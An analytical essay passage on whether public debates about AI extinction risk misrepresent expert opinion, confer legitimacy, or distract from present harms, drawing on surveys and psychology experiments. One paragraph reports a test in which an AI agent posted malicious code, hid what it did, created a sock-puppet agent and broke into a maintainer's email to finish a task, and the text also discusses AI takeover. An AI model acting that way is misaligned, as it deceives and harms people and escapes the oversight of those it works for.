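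The answers also change with the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task better than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. The forecasts reached even odds in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the gap of nearly seventy years is hard to justify. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates fell sharply when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but some critics doubt that most of them have any probability of extinction in mind until someone asks for one.

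Forecasts about the near future are easier to check. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on AI benchmarks for 2025, underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care. This record is some reason to listen to them about next year's models, but it is very little evidence of whether they can judge the chance of human extinction.

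Grace doesn't claim that her respondents' numbers are reliable, but she gives two reasons for collecting them. First, the survey shows that some people who work in AI do worry about extinction, contrary to the frequent claim that none do, which would be reassuring if it were true. Second, governments have to act on somebody's guess about the future, whether or not they admit it, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of the official in charge.

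Her first reason is the important one for false balance. The survey is weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, but fairly good evidence about what AI researchers believed in 2023. The charge that debates misrepresent expert opinion is a claim about what experts believe, so it fails if they are divided, however poorly founded their beliefs are. A critic can still argue that the researchers have no good grounds for their numbers, but would then have to give up the comparison with climate coverage, where the balance was called false because experts agreed.

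### The Hinton Lectures and the move from the margins

Müller and Bostrom (2016), who surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that some people were concerned about superintelligent AI, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. By 2026, senior people at the leading companies were publicly giving odds of extinction. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that Axios says drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher figures, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Marcus Williams of OpenAI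 reportedly put the chance at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

Experts look more alarmed in lists of named estimates than in surveys. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives figures for eleven well-known people, with a median of 20%, four times the median on two of Grace's three extinction questions. People become known for their estimates partly because the estimates are striking, and a researcher who says 2% seldom makes the news. The figures also aren't all estimates of the same thing, since "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or some other catastrophe.

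From 9 to 11 November 2026, Hinton hosted three evenings of lectures in a Toronto theatre. The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and had joined OpenAI's board that September. The organiser's page, the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026), lists the insurer Manulife and the telecoms company TELUS among the sponsors. It also lists a host, a lecturer and a moderator, but no opposing speaker.

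Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In a takeover, according to his definition quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems would pursue their own goals and be in charge as humans are now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

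A takeover is not the same as extinction, though it would still count as an existential catastrophe. Christiano said it was reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, and that even if they didn't, the takeover would end human self-determination. Wells's subheading attributes to him the claim that AI will probably kill most of us, which is stronger than those opening remarks support. Christiano's coin flip also can't count directly as a vote for "extinction is likely" in the seat allocation.

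Hinton told the audience that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Hinton compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

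The lectures are strong evidence that this view is no longer marginal. When a Nobel laureate and a board member of a leading AI company hold it, an organiser adds little to its standing by giving it a place on a panel, and a critic can't reasonably call it fringe. But the speakers' reputations do not make a takeover any more likely. Their estimates are not measurements, whatever Christiano's position at OpenAI or the size of Coxon's audience, and Axios quotes someone describing such estimates as "gut feeling".

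Christiano also offered evidence that others can check. He described a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user to press for the change, and broke into the maintainer's email. Anyone can ask how the testers set this up and try to reproduce it. The episode shows that an existing system will deceive people to finish a task. Concluding from it that there is a roughly even chance of AI takeover within three years requires several further assumptions about how fast the systems will improve and whether anyone will rein them in, and a sceptic in the theatre could have asked him to defend each one.

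## Whether a shared stage makes a weak position look stronger

Even when experts are divided, a debate can give a speaker more standing than he deserves for his arguments. Critics on both sides assume that this happens in debates about AI, and there are at least three ways it could. People may take publicity as a sign that the speaker matters, or an invitation as a sign that someone knowledgeable has vetted him. Or they may watch two experts disagree and conclude that experts in general are split. Psychologists have mostly tested the third.

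### Publicity

In a 1948 essay on mass communication, the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton argued that press and radio coverage raises the standing of people and causes, whether or not it is favourable. They thought audiences reason in a circle, assuming that important people get into the news and concluding that anyone in the news must be important. One of their examples was an advertisement in which a prominent person praises a product. The endorsement helps the product, but it also raises the endorser's standing, because the advertiser has treated his opinion as worth printing.

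Lazarsfeld and Merton applied the idea to public issues as well as to people, and its application to issues is what should worry AI ethics critics. If attention gives an issue standing, a debate on whether AI could cause extinction would make the question more respectable even when the sceptics win, and LeCun and Mitchell would have contributed to that by taking part in the Toronto debate. But a hostile newspaper profile would have the same effect and reach more people, so the argument applies more strongly to front-page coverage than to debates. Lazarsfeld and Merton also only argued that the effect exists and didn't run an experiment to test it.

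### The invitation

Levy (2019), a philosopher, argues in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* that an invitation to speak is itself evidence. No-platforming means preventing someone from taking part in a public debate because other people consider their beliefs dangerous or unacceptable. Levy thinks defenders of open debate look only at the speaker's arguments and the replies to them, and overlook the higher-order evidence that the invitation gives the audience.

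He explains higher-order evidence with a restaurant bill. You and a friend each work out half the bill, and you get £34 while she gets £36. You know she is about as good at arithmetic as you are, so you should become less confident in your answer, even though you haven't found a mistake. If the sum were difficult and she had a doctorate in mathematics, you should probably accept her figure. An invitation to speak works rather like the doctorate. It suggests that the speaker is competent and sincere, which makes it harder for a listener to dismiss the speaker's disagreement as ignorance or a joke.

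How much credibility a platform gives a speaker depends on who chose the speaker and how selectively. A man who speaks from a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner has chosen himself, so he gains none and may lose some. Someone who gives a TED talk gains a lot. Levy also mentions a documentary claiming that root-canal treatment causes cancer, which gained slightly more credibility from being on Netflix than it would have from being on YouTube, where anybody can upload a film.

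Levy's most important claim for debates is that nobody can cancel this credibility by arguing well. If a university invites a climate sceptic, a later speaker or an audience member can rebut what she says about the climate, but the invitation still suggests that she is credible. To discount it, the audience would have to learn that she was invited for some other reason, such as a large donation or being the dean's cousin. Levy concludes that when we have good reason to think a speaker is wrong, we have a reason to deny her a platform, and that this reason is sometimes strong enough to justify doing so.

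By this reasoning, Bengio would have kept the credibility he gained from appearing in Toronto even if Mitchell had refuted everything he said there. He can't have gained much, though, because the audience already knew he had won the Turing Award. People learn more from the invitation when a speaker has few formal credentials, as Yudkowsky does.

Unlike a lecture, a debate also suggests that the two sides are a fair match. Levy told a reader of his essay that creationists have deliberately sought debates with well-known scientists so they can say the debates took place. Taking part benefits them even if they lose. The side with lower standing presumably gains most from this, and in 2023 that was the side warning of extinction. It is less clear which side that is now.

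### Refusing also sends a signal

The main objection to Levy is that refusing someone a platform is also higher-order evidence, and can be just as misleading. In *Weighing the costs*, Peters and Nottelmann (2021) argue that if a university keeps dissenters out, outsiders have a reason to trust its conclusions less, because nobody there has had to defend them against a committed opponent. The excluded speakers can say that the university silenced them, and some of the public will believe it.

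Peters and Nottelmann also doubt that hosts can reliably tell which views are false. They cite experiments in which people with strong feelings about an issue rated arguments for their own side more highly, even after researchers had encouraged them to be objective. People's judgement may therefore be worst when they most want to exclude a speaker.

Having someone else present the excluded view may be a poor substitute for inviting a person who holds it. In one experiment, 47 people discussed in groups how much compensation an accident victim should get. One member of each group, who worked for the researchers, argued from a script for a high payment. Some groups knew he was playing devil's advocate, and others thought he meant it. The people who thought he meant it came up with more ideas on both sides of the question, although his arguments were the same. The sample is small, but the result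 gives an organiser some reason to invite LeCun instead of asking the moderator to present his case.

Levy had conceded part of this two years earlier. When a reader pointed out that excluded speakers pose as persecuted truth-tellers, he agreed that the risk was real and that it also involved higher-order evidence. But he saw a risk on both sides, and thought that which was bigger was partly an empirical question and might vary by issue. Levy (2019), in *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, calls misleading evidence of this kind a "powerful consideration" in favour of no-platforming some speakers. Peters and Nottelmann read this as a more modest claim than that it can justify a refusal. Levy (2025), in *Refusing debate*, accepts that no-platforming may have drawbacks that have to be considered case by case. He adds that a topic which should be open to debate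 in one forum need not be equally open in another.

Veber (2021), in *The Epistemology of No Platforming*, thinks an invitation usually gives a speaker little credibility, and that this credibility is easy to cancel. Universities often invite athletes and celebrities because they fill the room. In 2002 a student organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited Gene Ray, who called himself the wisest man on Earth, to defend Time Cube, his theory of the universe, apparently as a prank. Anyone who took the invitation as a sign of credibility can look up the theory and change their mind. Veber suggests that a host worried about sending the wrong signal can explain why it invited the speaker and say that practically everyone knows he is wrong.

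This works for Gene Ray but not for debates on AI extinction. Someone who looks up the risk after a debate will find distinguished scientists on both sides, and an organiser can't truthfully announce that practically everyone knows one side is wrong.

Levy's way of cancelling the signal, by discrediting the speaker or the host, doesn't work well here either. In *Bad Beliefs* he observes that accusations of vested interest seldom help ordinary people identify the real experts, since both sides make them. Both sides make them in the dispute over AI too.

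The larger difficulty with applying Levy's argument to AI is that it covers only speakers we have good reason to think are wrong. If Bengio's view deserves a hearing, inviting him didn't mislead the Toronto audience. One reader asked Levy about speakers who claim that the accepted evidence is mistaken, and he replied that we don't have to reopen a question whenever someone disputes the answer. This is a fair reply to a creationist, but whether AI could cause extinction is still an open question. A critic who wants to use Levy's argument against a debate must first show that one side is wrong, and the debate exists because nobody has shown that to everyone's satisfaction.

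### One expert on each side

An audience can also be misled even if neither speaker impresses it. If it sees one expert argue for a claim and one argue against it, it may treat the two as a representative sample of expert opinion.

Presenting a weak position alongside a strong one can mislead even well-informed people. *Bad Beliefs* recounts an admission by Naomi Oreskes, co-author of *Merchants of Doubt*, a history of industry campaigns against inconvenient science. In the early 1990s, she taught an earth science class at Dartmouth College "both sides" of the debate on acid rain, using the arguments of a soil scientist named Edward Krug. Krug had claimed that natural processes caused most of the change in soil acidity. Other scientists had refuted him in 1984, but magazines and television kept presenting his view as one side of a dispute.

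Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, suggests several reasons why people make this mistake. They find it hard to discount evidence even when they know how it was selected. In an earlier experiment, people who saw an interview with a prison guard generalised from him to other guards, even though they knew the interviewer had chosen him for his unusual cruelty. Two opposing comments may also make people think of two camps, which pulls their estimates towards an even split, or may simply leave them unsure. Debate audiences are exposed to all of these influences, because organisers choose speakers because they disagree and seat them in two teams.

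### Experiments on balanced coverage

Speers and Lewis's surveys couldn't show how balanced coverage affects readers, but Dixon and Clarke (2013) tested this directly in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*. They randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles: one with claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with only claims against it, one with only claims for it, and one with unrelated information. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines did not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

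The pair used the same design with 320 undergraduates in *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013). Koehler, who reviewed this line of research, reports that readers of the balanced articles consistently perceived more disagreement and less certainty among experts. He also points out that these readers had no other information. A person who knows nothing about vaccine research and reads that some people see a link while others deny it can reasonably conclude that opinion is divided.

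Other early results were mixed. In a 2004 study by Corbett and Durfee, adding other research findings to a news article changed readers' sense of how certain the science was, but adding comments from an expert who disagreed had no reliable effect. Debates mostly consist of experts who disagree, so we shouldn't assume that every kind of balance misleads people. When Jensen and Hurley (2012) gave people pairs of articles on two scientific controversies, conflicting articles made readers less certain about one controversy and more certain about the other.

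#### When the audience knows the true split

Koehler wanted to know whether balance would still mislead people who had been given the exact numbers. In his first study, which he ran in three versions, just under 800 people estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films from a table showing how many critics liked each one, disliked it or were lukewarm. Critics had agreed that five of the films were good and were lukewarm or divided about the others. Some participants saw only the table, while others also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst, labelled as such.

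The people who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. The effects were 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in the first two versions and 0.59 in the third, in which participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. These effects are modest, and they look even smaller in raw scores. The gap between good and mediocre films shrank by about one point in a hundred or less in the first two versions, and by nearly five in the third.

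People's general impression of the critics changed much more. In the third version, those who had read opposing excerpts rated the critics' agreement about one standard deviation lower than those who saw only the tables. They may partly have been describing the excerpts, which did conflict. A third group, who had read two typical reviews of each film, saw more agreement among the critics than the tables-only group did. So a panel whose members all agree, like the one Senator Sanders held, may lead an audience to overestimate how much experts agree.

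Koehler's second study was closer to a public debate. It used a panel of leading American economists who regularly say whether they agree with statements about policy. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements, with the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements, with 93% saying a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules and 86% approving of letting taxis charge more at busy times. They were split on whether automation was holding down wages and on whether a higher minimum wage would reduce jobs for low-skilled workers. About half the participants also read two comments, one from an economist on each side.

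When the economists largely agreed, people who read the two comments perceived considerably less agreement than people who saw only the percentages. When the economists were split, the comments made little difference. The comments also made people less likely to think there was enough agreement on the first two issues to guide government policy. The effects were again modest. The interaction between comments and consensus accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement and 2% in the policy answers. It didn't matter whether the percentages came before or after the comments.

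When Koehler asked people how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement, the distortion was smaller than on his other measures, and too small to distinguish from chance. People seem to have kept the numbers in mind better when they had to give a number than when they were asked for an impression.

#### A balanced article on climate change

Cook and colleagues ran a similar test on global warming, a subject on which many people already have firm opinions. Their first experiment had 714 American participants in five groups. Four of the groups read a mock news article in which climate scientists presented evidence that humans were causing the warming and contrarian scientists then rejected it. Before the article, some read that 97% of climate scientists agree on human causes, some read an explanation of how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse people about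 the science, and some read both. The averages were as follows.

| What the group read | Perceived agreement among scientists | Trust in climate scientists | Trust in contrarian scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% | 3.35 | 3.34 |
| Article only | 63.5% | 3.26 | 3.38 |
| 97% figure, then article | 86.1% | 3.47 | 3.46 |
| Tobacco explanation, then article | 70.0% | 3.28 | 3.20 |
| Both, then article | 83.9% | 3.44 | 3.27 |

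The article alone lowered perceived agreement by 5.4 percentage points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was barely statistically significant. The effect was larger among supporters of free markets. The article had no significant effect on whether people accepted that humans were warming the planet or on which policies they supported. Even people who hadn't read the article underestimated the scientists' agreement by about 28 points, so one balanced article can explain only a little of that error, though years of such articles might explain more.

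The 97% figure helped a great deal, though the answers of people who had just read it still averaged 86%. Everyone who read the figure also read the article, so the experiment can't show whether the article caused the shortfall. Koehler's results suggest that the article caused some of it.

The experiments came closest to measuring legitimacy conferral when they asked participants how much they trusted contrarian scientists, and the article didn't significantly change that trust. This is evidence against the idea that people gain standing merely by appearing opposite a recognised expert, but it isn't strong evidence. The questions were about contrarians in general, not the ones in the article, and a mock news story read online has none of the prestige that Levy thinks an invitation carries. In addition, participants who read nothing trusted contrarians as much as they trusted climate scientists,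 so there was no gap in trust for the article to close.

The bottom three rows fit Levy's account a little better. People who had read the 97% figure perceived much more agreement, but they trusted contrarians no less. Average trust was lowest in the two groups that had read about the tobacco industry's fake debate, which gave them reason to question why the contrarians were there. The differences are small, but Levy would expect this pattern, since he thinks speakers lose the credibility a platform gives them only when people learn something discreditable about how the speakers got that platform.

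#### Whether the source matters

Imundo and Rapp also studied balanced coverage of climate change and found that it can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022). Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* adds that the pattern held whatever the source of the contrarian view. But people gave climate deniers less weight if they had read a statement emphasising the broad agreement among experts.

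If the source makes no difference, critics who complain about a speaker's credentials are worrying about the wrong thing. Replacing Yudkowsky with Bengio would make the panel more distinguished, but the audience would still see one person on each side and might draw the same conclusion about how experts are divided.

### How far the results apply to AI

Most of these experiments used questions with a known answer. Vaccines don't cause autism, humans are warming the planet, and Koehler knew how his economists had voted, so he could tell when balance had misled people. In a debate about AI, whether the audience has been misled depends on the resolution.

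In Koehler's second study, opposing comments hardly changed how much agreement people perceived on the minimum wage, where the economists split 38% to 36%. On whether AI carries at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, AI researchers are closer to that split than to the economists' near-unanimity on a carbon tax. If Koehler's result carries over, a debate on that question with one speaker on each side should do little harm. On whether extinction is likely, which few researchers seem to think, the same format could make those who think so look much more numerous than they are. A debate on whether the risk is negligible could do the same for the sceptics.

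The participants in these experiments also read for a few minutes, whereas a debate audience watches people argue for an hour or two. Koehler suggests that a video of two experts debating might have misled people more than his written comments did, because individual cases often influence people more than statistics do, but he didn't test this. Psychologists in Erfurt have since run experiments on discussions. A debate could also mislead people less, since an audience that hears both arguments at length may notice that one is poor.

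How much a shared stage helps a weak position depends on how well the audience can tell a good argument from a good performance. Levy doubts that it can. In *Bad Beliefs* he writes that many scientists have learned from bad experience that a practised creationist seems to have an answer to everything. Some creationists also raise objections so quickly that no opponent could answer more than a few. When a practised debater is on stage, this is a stronger reason to worry than any of the experimental results, because the experiments left out debating skill.

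Critics of AI debates mainly complain that the event gives a speaker or a view more standing, and none of these researchers measured that. They mostly asked what people believed about a claim or about how far experts agreed. The Toronto vote doesn't measure standing either. Someone who thought the idea of extinction absurd might have heard Bengio, come to see it as a respectable view, and still voted against the resolution. The results would show no change in his opinion.

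Organisers could easily test whether a shared stage makes a weak position look stronger. The Munk Debates already poll the audience before and after each event, and could also ask people how many AI researchers they think agree with each side and whether they think each speaker is worth listening to. If the event sold out, organisers could ask the same questions of people who tried to get tickets but couldn't, as a rough comparison group.

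## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

An AI ethics critic could accept that a debate on extinction represents the experts fairly and still object that the event should have covered another subject, such as biased software. She is right in the narrowest sense, because a hall can't hold both debates on the same night. The much broader claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms covers at least four kinds of loss, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

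| Where the loss would occur | What would have to happen | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, disinformation or jobs | Experiments on what people read or watch |
| News coverage | Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms | Counts of both kinds of story over time |
| Research | Money and researchers move away from present harms | Tracing what funders and researchers would otherwise have done |
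| Law | Legislators drop or weaken rules on present harms | Comparing legislatures that took up extinction with others that didn't |

Researchers have run experiments on public concern, but the evidence on news, research and law is mostly counts. These show how much attention present harms received, but not how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### The argument, premise by premise

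Swoboda and colleagues restated the distraction claim as an argument with explicit premises. The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- politicians focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist one day.

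The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

Swoboda and colleagues find the first premise largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they were in arguments over tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. There is also some evidence against the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future. Google's chief executive publicly called his own product's biased images "unacceptable", and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed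 several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

The second premise assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two possibilities. If the attention and money available for problems AI may cause are fixed, any spent on extinction is lost to present harms. But alarm about extinction might also persuade people that AI's effects in general deserve more attention, and present harms might then get more than they otherwise would. Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, thinks only evidence can show which happens.

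Swoboda and colleagues concede that talk of extinction could distract somewhat from present harms. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

The paper raises reasonable doubts about cause and effect, but a few anecdotes about Google, OpenAI and California can't establish what companies and politicians usually do. It also makes the critics' argument harder to defend than necessary by requiring all four effects, when one that is real and large would be enough. The four leave out the most straightforward mechanism, the limited time of legislatures and academics, which Richards and colleagues described. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.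 His employer therefore has an interest in the conclusion that its warnings do no harm.

### What people worry about after reading about extinction

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

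Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four main groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be consistent across topics.

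Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this "capability" question mixed two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three measures. The table shows the effects of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks an effect that remained statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons.

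| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines changed people's views of existential risk as expected. Only one result supports the distraction claim, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. That fall was probably a fluke, because it did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random.

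Some commentators have read the results as evidence that talk of extinction increases concern about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the extinction headlines clearly had this effect. They did in the first study, but the increase was smaller in the third and was not statistically significant after the correction. An earlier experiment by Friedrich, which Häggström describes as preliminary, found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics. On the evidence so far, reading about extinction has little effect on concern about present harms, and any effect is as likely to be an increase as a decrease.

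Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if existential harm could mean human extinction. They may have been giving general impressions of how bad each sounded.

The experiments are also limited as evidence about debates. Participants saw only five headlines, far less than three years of news, and none watched people argue. More importantly, a rating scale lets people give every danger a high score, whereas distraction means that one danger loses attention when another gains it. The first two studies also asked people to rank risks, but the published article tests the distraction claim on the ratings. Hoes made a more careful claim than the article's title does when she said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming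 than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### When people have to choose

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues had 1,063 Americans choose between 18 messages about AI for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

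Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds put it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

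If extinction competes with present harms for the public's concern, it appears to be losing. But three messages per theme are a small sample of what one could say. A single badly received message, about an AI therapist, pulled down the average for mental health. And the test measured what would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. A message that fails to do that can still get extensive newspaper coverage.

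The team's members work for the Seismic Foundation, the consultancy Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children because that would create demand for laws that also address extinction. An ethics critic may dislike this use of her subject, but people who follow the advice will be talking about present harms.

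None of this shows how institutions respond to talk of extinction. A voter can remain just as worried about biased software while an editor gives extinction the front page, a foundation changes its priorities or a committee chairman schedules hearings on superintelligence. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of treating AI as human. They think Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

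### News coverage

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives some idea of how much space extinction takes up in news coverage. The researchers used a language model to find and classify the harms described in 12,385 online articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories.

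Of the American articles, 37.3% dealt with socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31.1% with malicious use, and 20.2% with discrimination and toxic content. The category that includes loss of control over AI appeared in 20.0%, but it also covers systems that are unreliable or hard to interpret, so the share of articles about extinction must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller. Articles in this category tended to be about catastrophe in conservative outlets and about the weaknesses of products like ChatGPT in left-wing ones.

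These figures count against the idea that extinction dominated the news. They don't show whether it displaced coverage of present harms, because Allaham and colleagues report totals for the whole period. A test would have to check whether stories about discrimination became rarer in the months when stories about extinction multiplied. The researchers also had to leave out articles behind paywalls, and they could retrieve only about a sixth of the articles they had identified. Front-page stories may also matter more than the total number of stories if politicians respond to them.

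### Grants and researchers

Grunewald examined how attention and funding for present harms changed in 2023, after interest in extinction surged that spring. Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues both rely on this analysis, so their agreement that present harms did not lose attention or funding is less independent than it looks.

Grunewald found that search interest in AI ethics researchers and organisations was mostly no lower after the surge of interest in extinction than before it. Some prominent critics, including Whittaker and Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before. A statistical model detected no effect of interest in extinction on searches for most topics, though it linked that interest to fewer searches about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The model assumed that no outside event had influenced both interest in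 extinction and the other searches, which is unlikely.

Funding for work on present harms did not suddenly collapse in 2023. In August of that year the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Ford also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the surge in talk of extinction. The figures also don't show what has happened to funding since.

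A shift in talent would be harder to see. Price mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* article about elite universities becoming "fixated on the AI apocalypse", in which critics complained of an obsession with one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of others. A doctoral student can write only one thesis, but her choice of AI safety takes nothing from research on bias if she would otherwise have worked on advertising software. Likewise, a donor who cares only about extinction would not otherwise have funded research on bias. None of these studies asked donors or students what they would have done instead.

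### Laws on both fronts

If extinction dominated policymaking, it should appear in what policymakers write. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed reports by AI committees in 18 American states. Eleven of the 18 discussed discrimination and toxic content. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although 48% of the research papers used for comparison did. Concern about loss of control therefore can't have crowded out other topics in these reports.

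According to the researchers, these reports still gave present harms too little attention, but for a different reason. The committees described AI's benefits in much more depth than its risks, and they listed no risks at all in agriculture. Companies also had plenty of influence without talk of extinction. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry. That weakens *Nature*'s complaint that talk of extinction lets executives dominate the discussion. But state committees are not the most likely place for debates about superintelligence, so talk of extinction could still be crowding out present harms in Congress or at international meetings.

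Talk of extinction did crowd out present harms, in a small way, at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend this emphasis by comparing it with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. That may be a good reason, but the time still went to one set of dangers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later thought apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee did not rule out catastrophe. The same paper argues that such a list also neglects people in poorer countries, whose losses would not show up in surveys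 of Americans and Britons.

Since then, lawmakers have worked on both kinds of problem. By one count that Migineishvili and colleagues cite, the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. Freire and colleagues describe newer rules on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. New York requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both when a conversation starts and every three hours if it continues. California requires a clear notice whenever a user might be misled, and repeated notices for minors. By late 2026, several states were suing OpenAI over harm to users, and members of Congress had put forward bills on frontier AI, the most capable systems.

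Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, once believed that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but has publicly said he was wrong. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he says he thinks the evidence has not borne out such an effect on either individual opinion or the coalitions that lobby for laws. He says the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they are generally unwilling to work together.

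He may be right, but growth on both fronts doesn't prove it. Suppose that ChatGPT's popularity alone would have produced *g* new laws on present harms. Alarm about extinction then brings in legislators who pass another *s*, but it also takes up time in which they would have passed *d*. The number of laws on present harms changes by

*g* + *s* − *d*

which can be positive even when extinction did far more harm than good. If *g* is 60, *s* is 5 and *d* is 20, the statute book gains 45 laws and an observer sees no sign of distraction, although there would have been 60 without the alarm. If *s* is 20 and *d* is 5, alarm about extinction has helped, and the total is 75. Counting laws gives only the total. To separate *s* from *d*, someone would have to compare similar legislatures that spent different amounts of time on frontier AI, or find bills on present harms that failed because a committee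 ran out of time.

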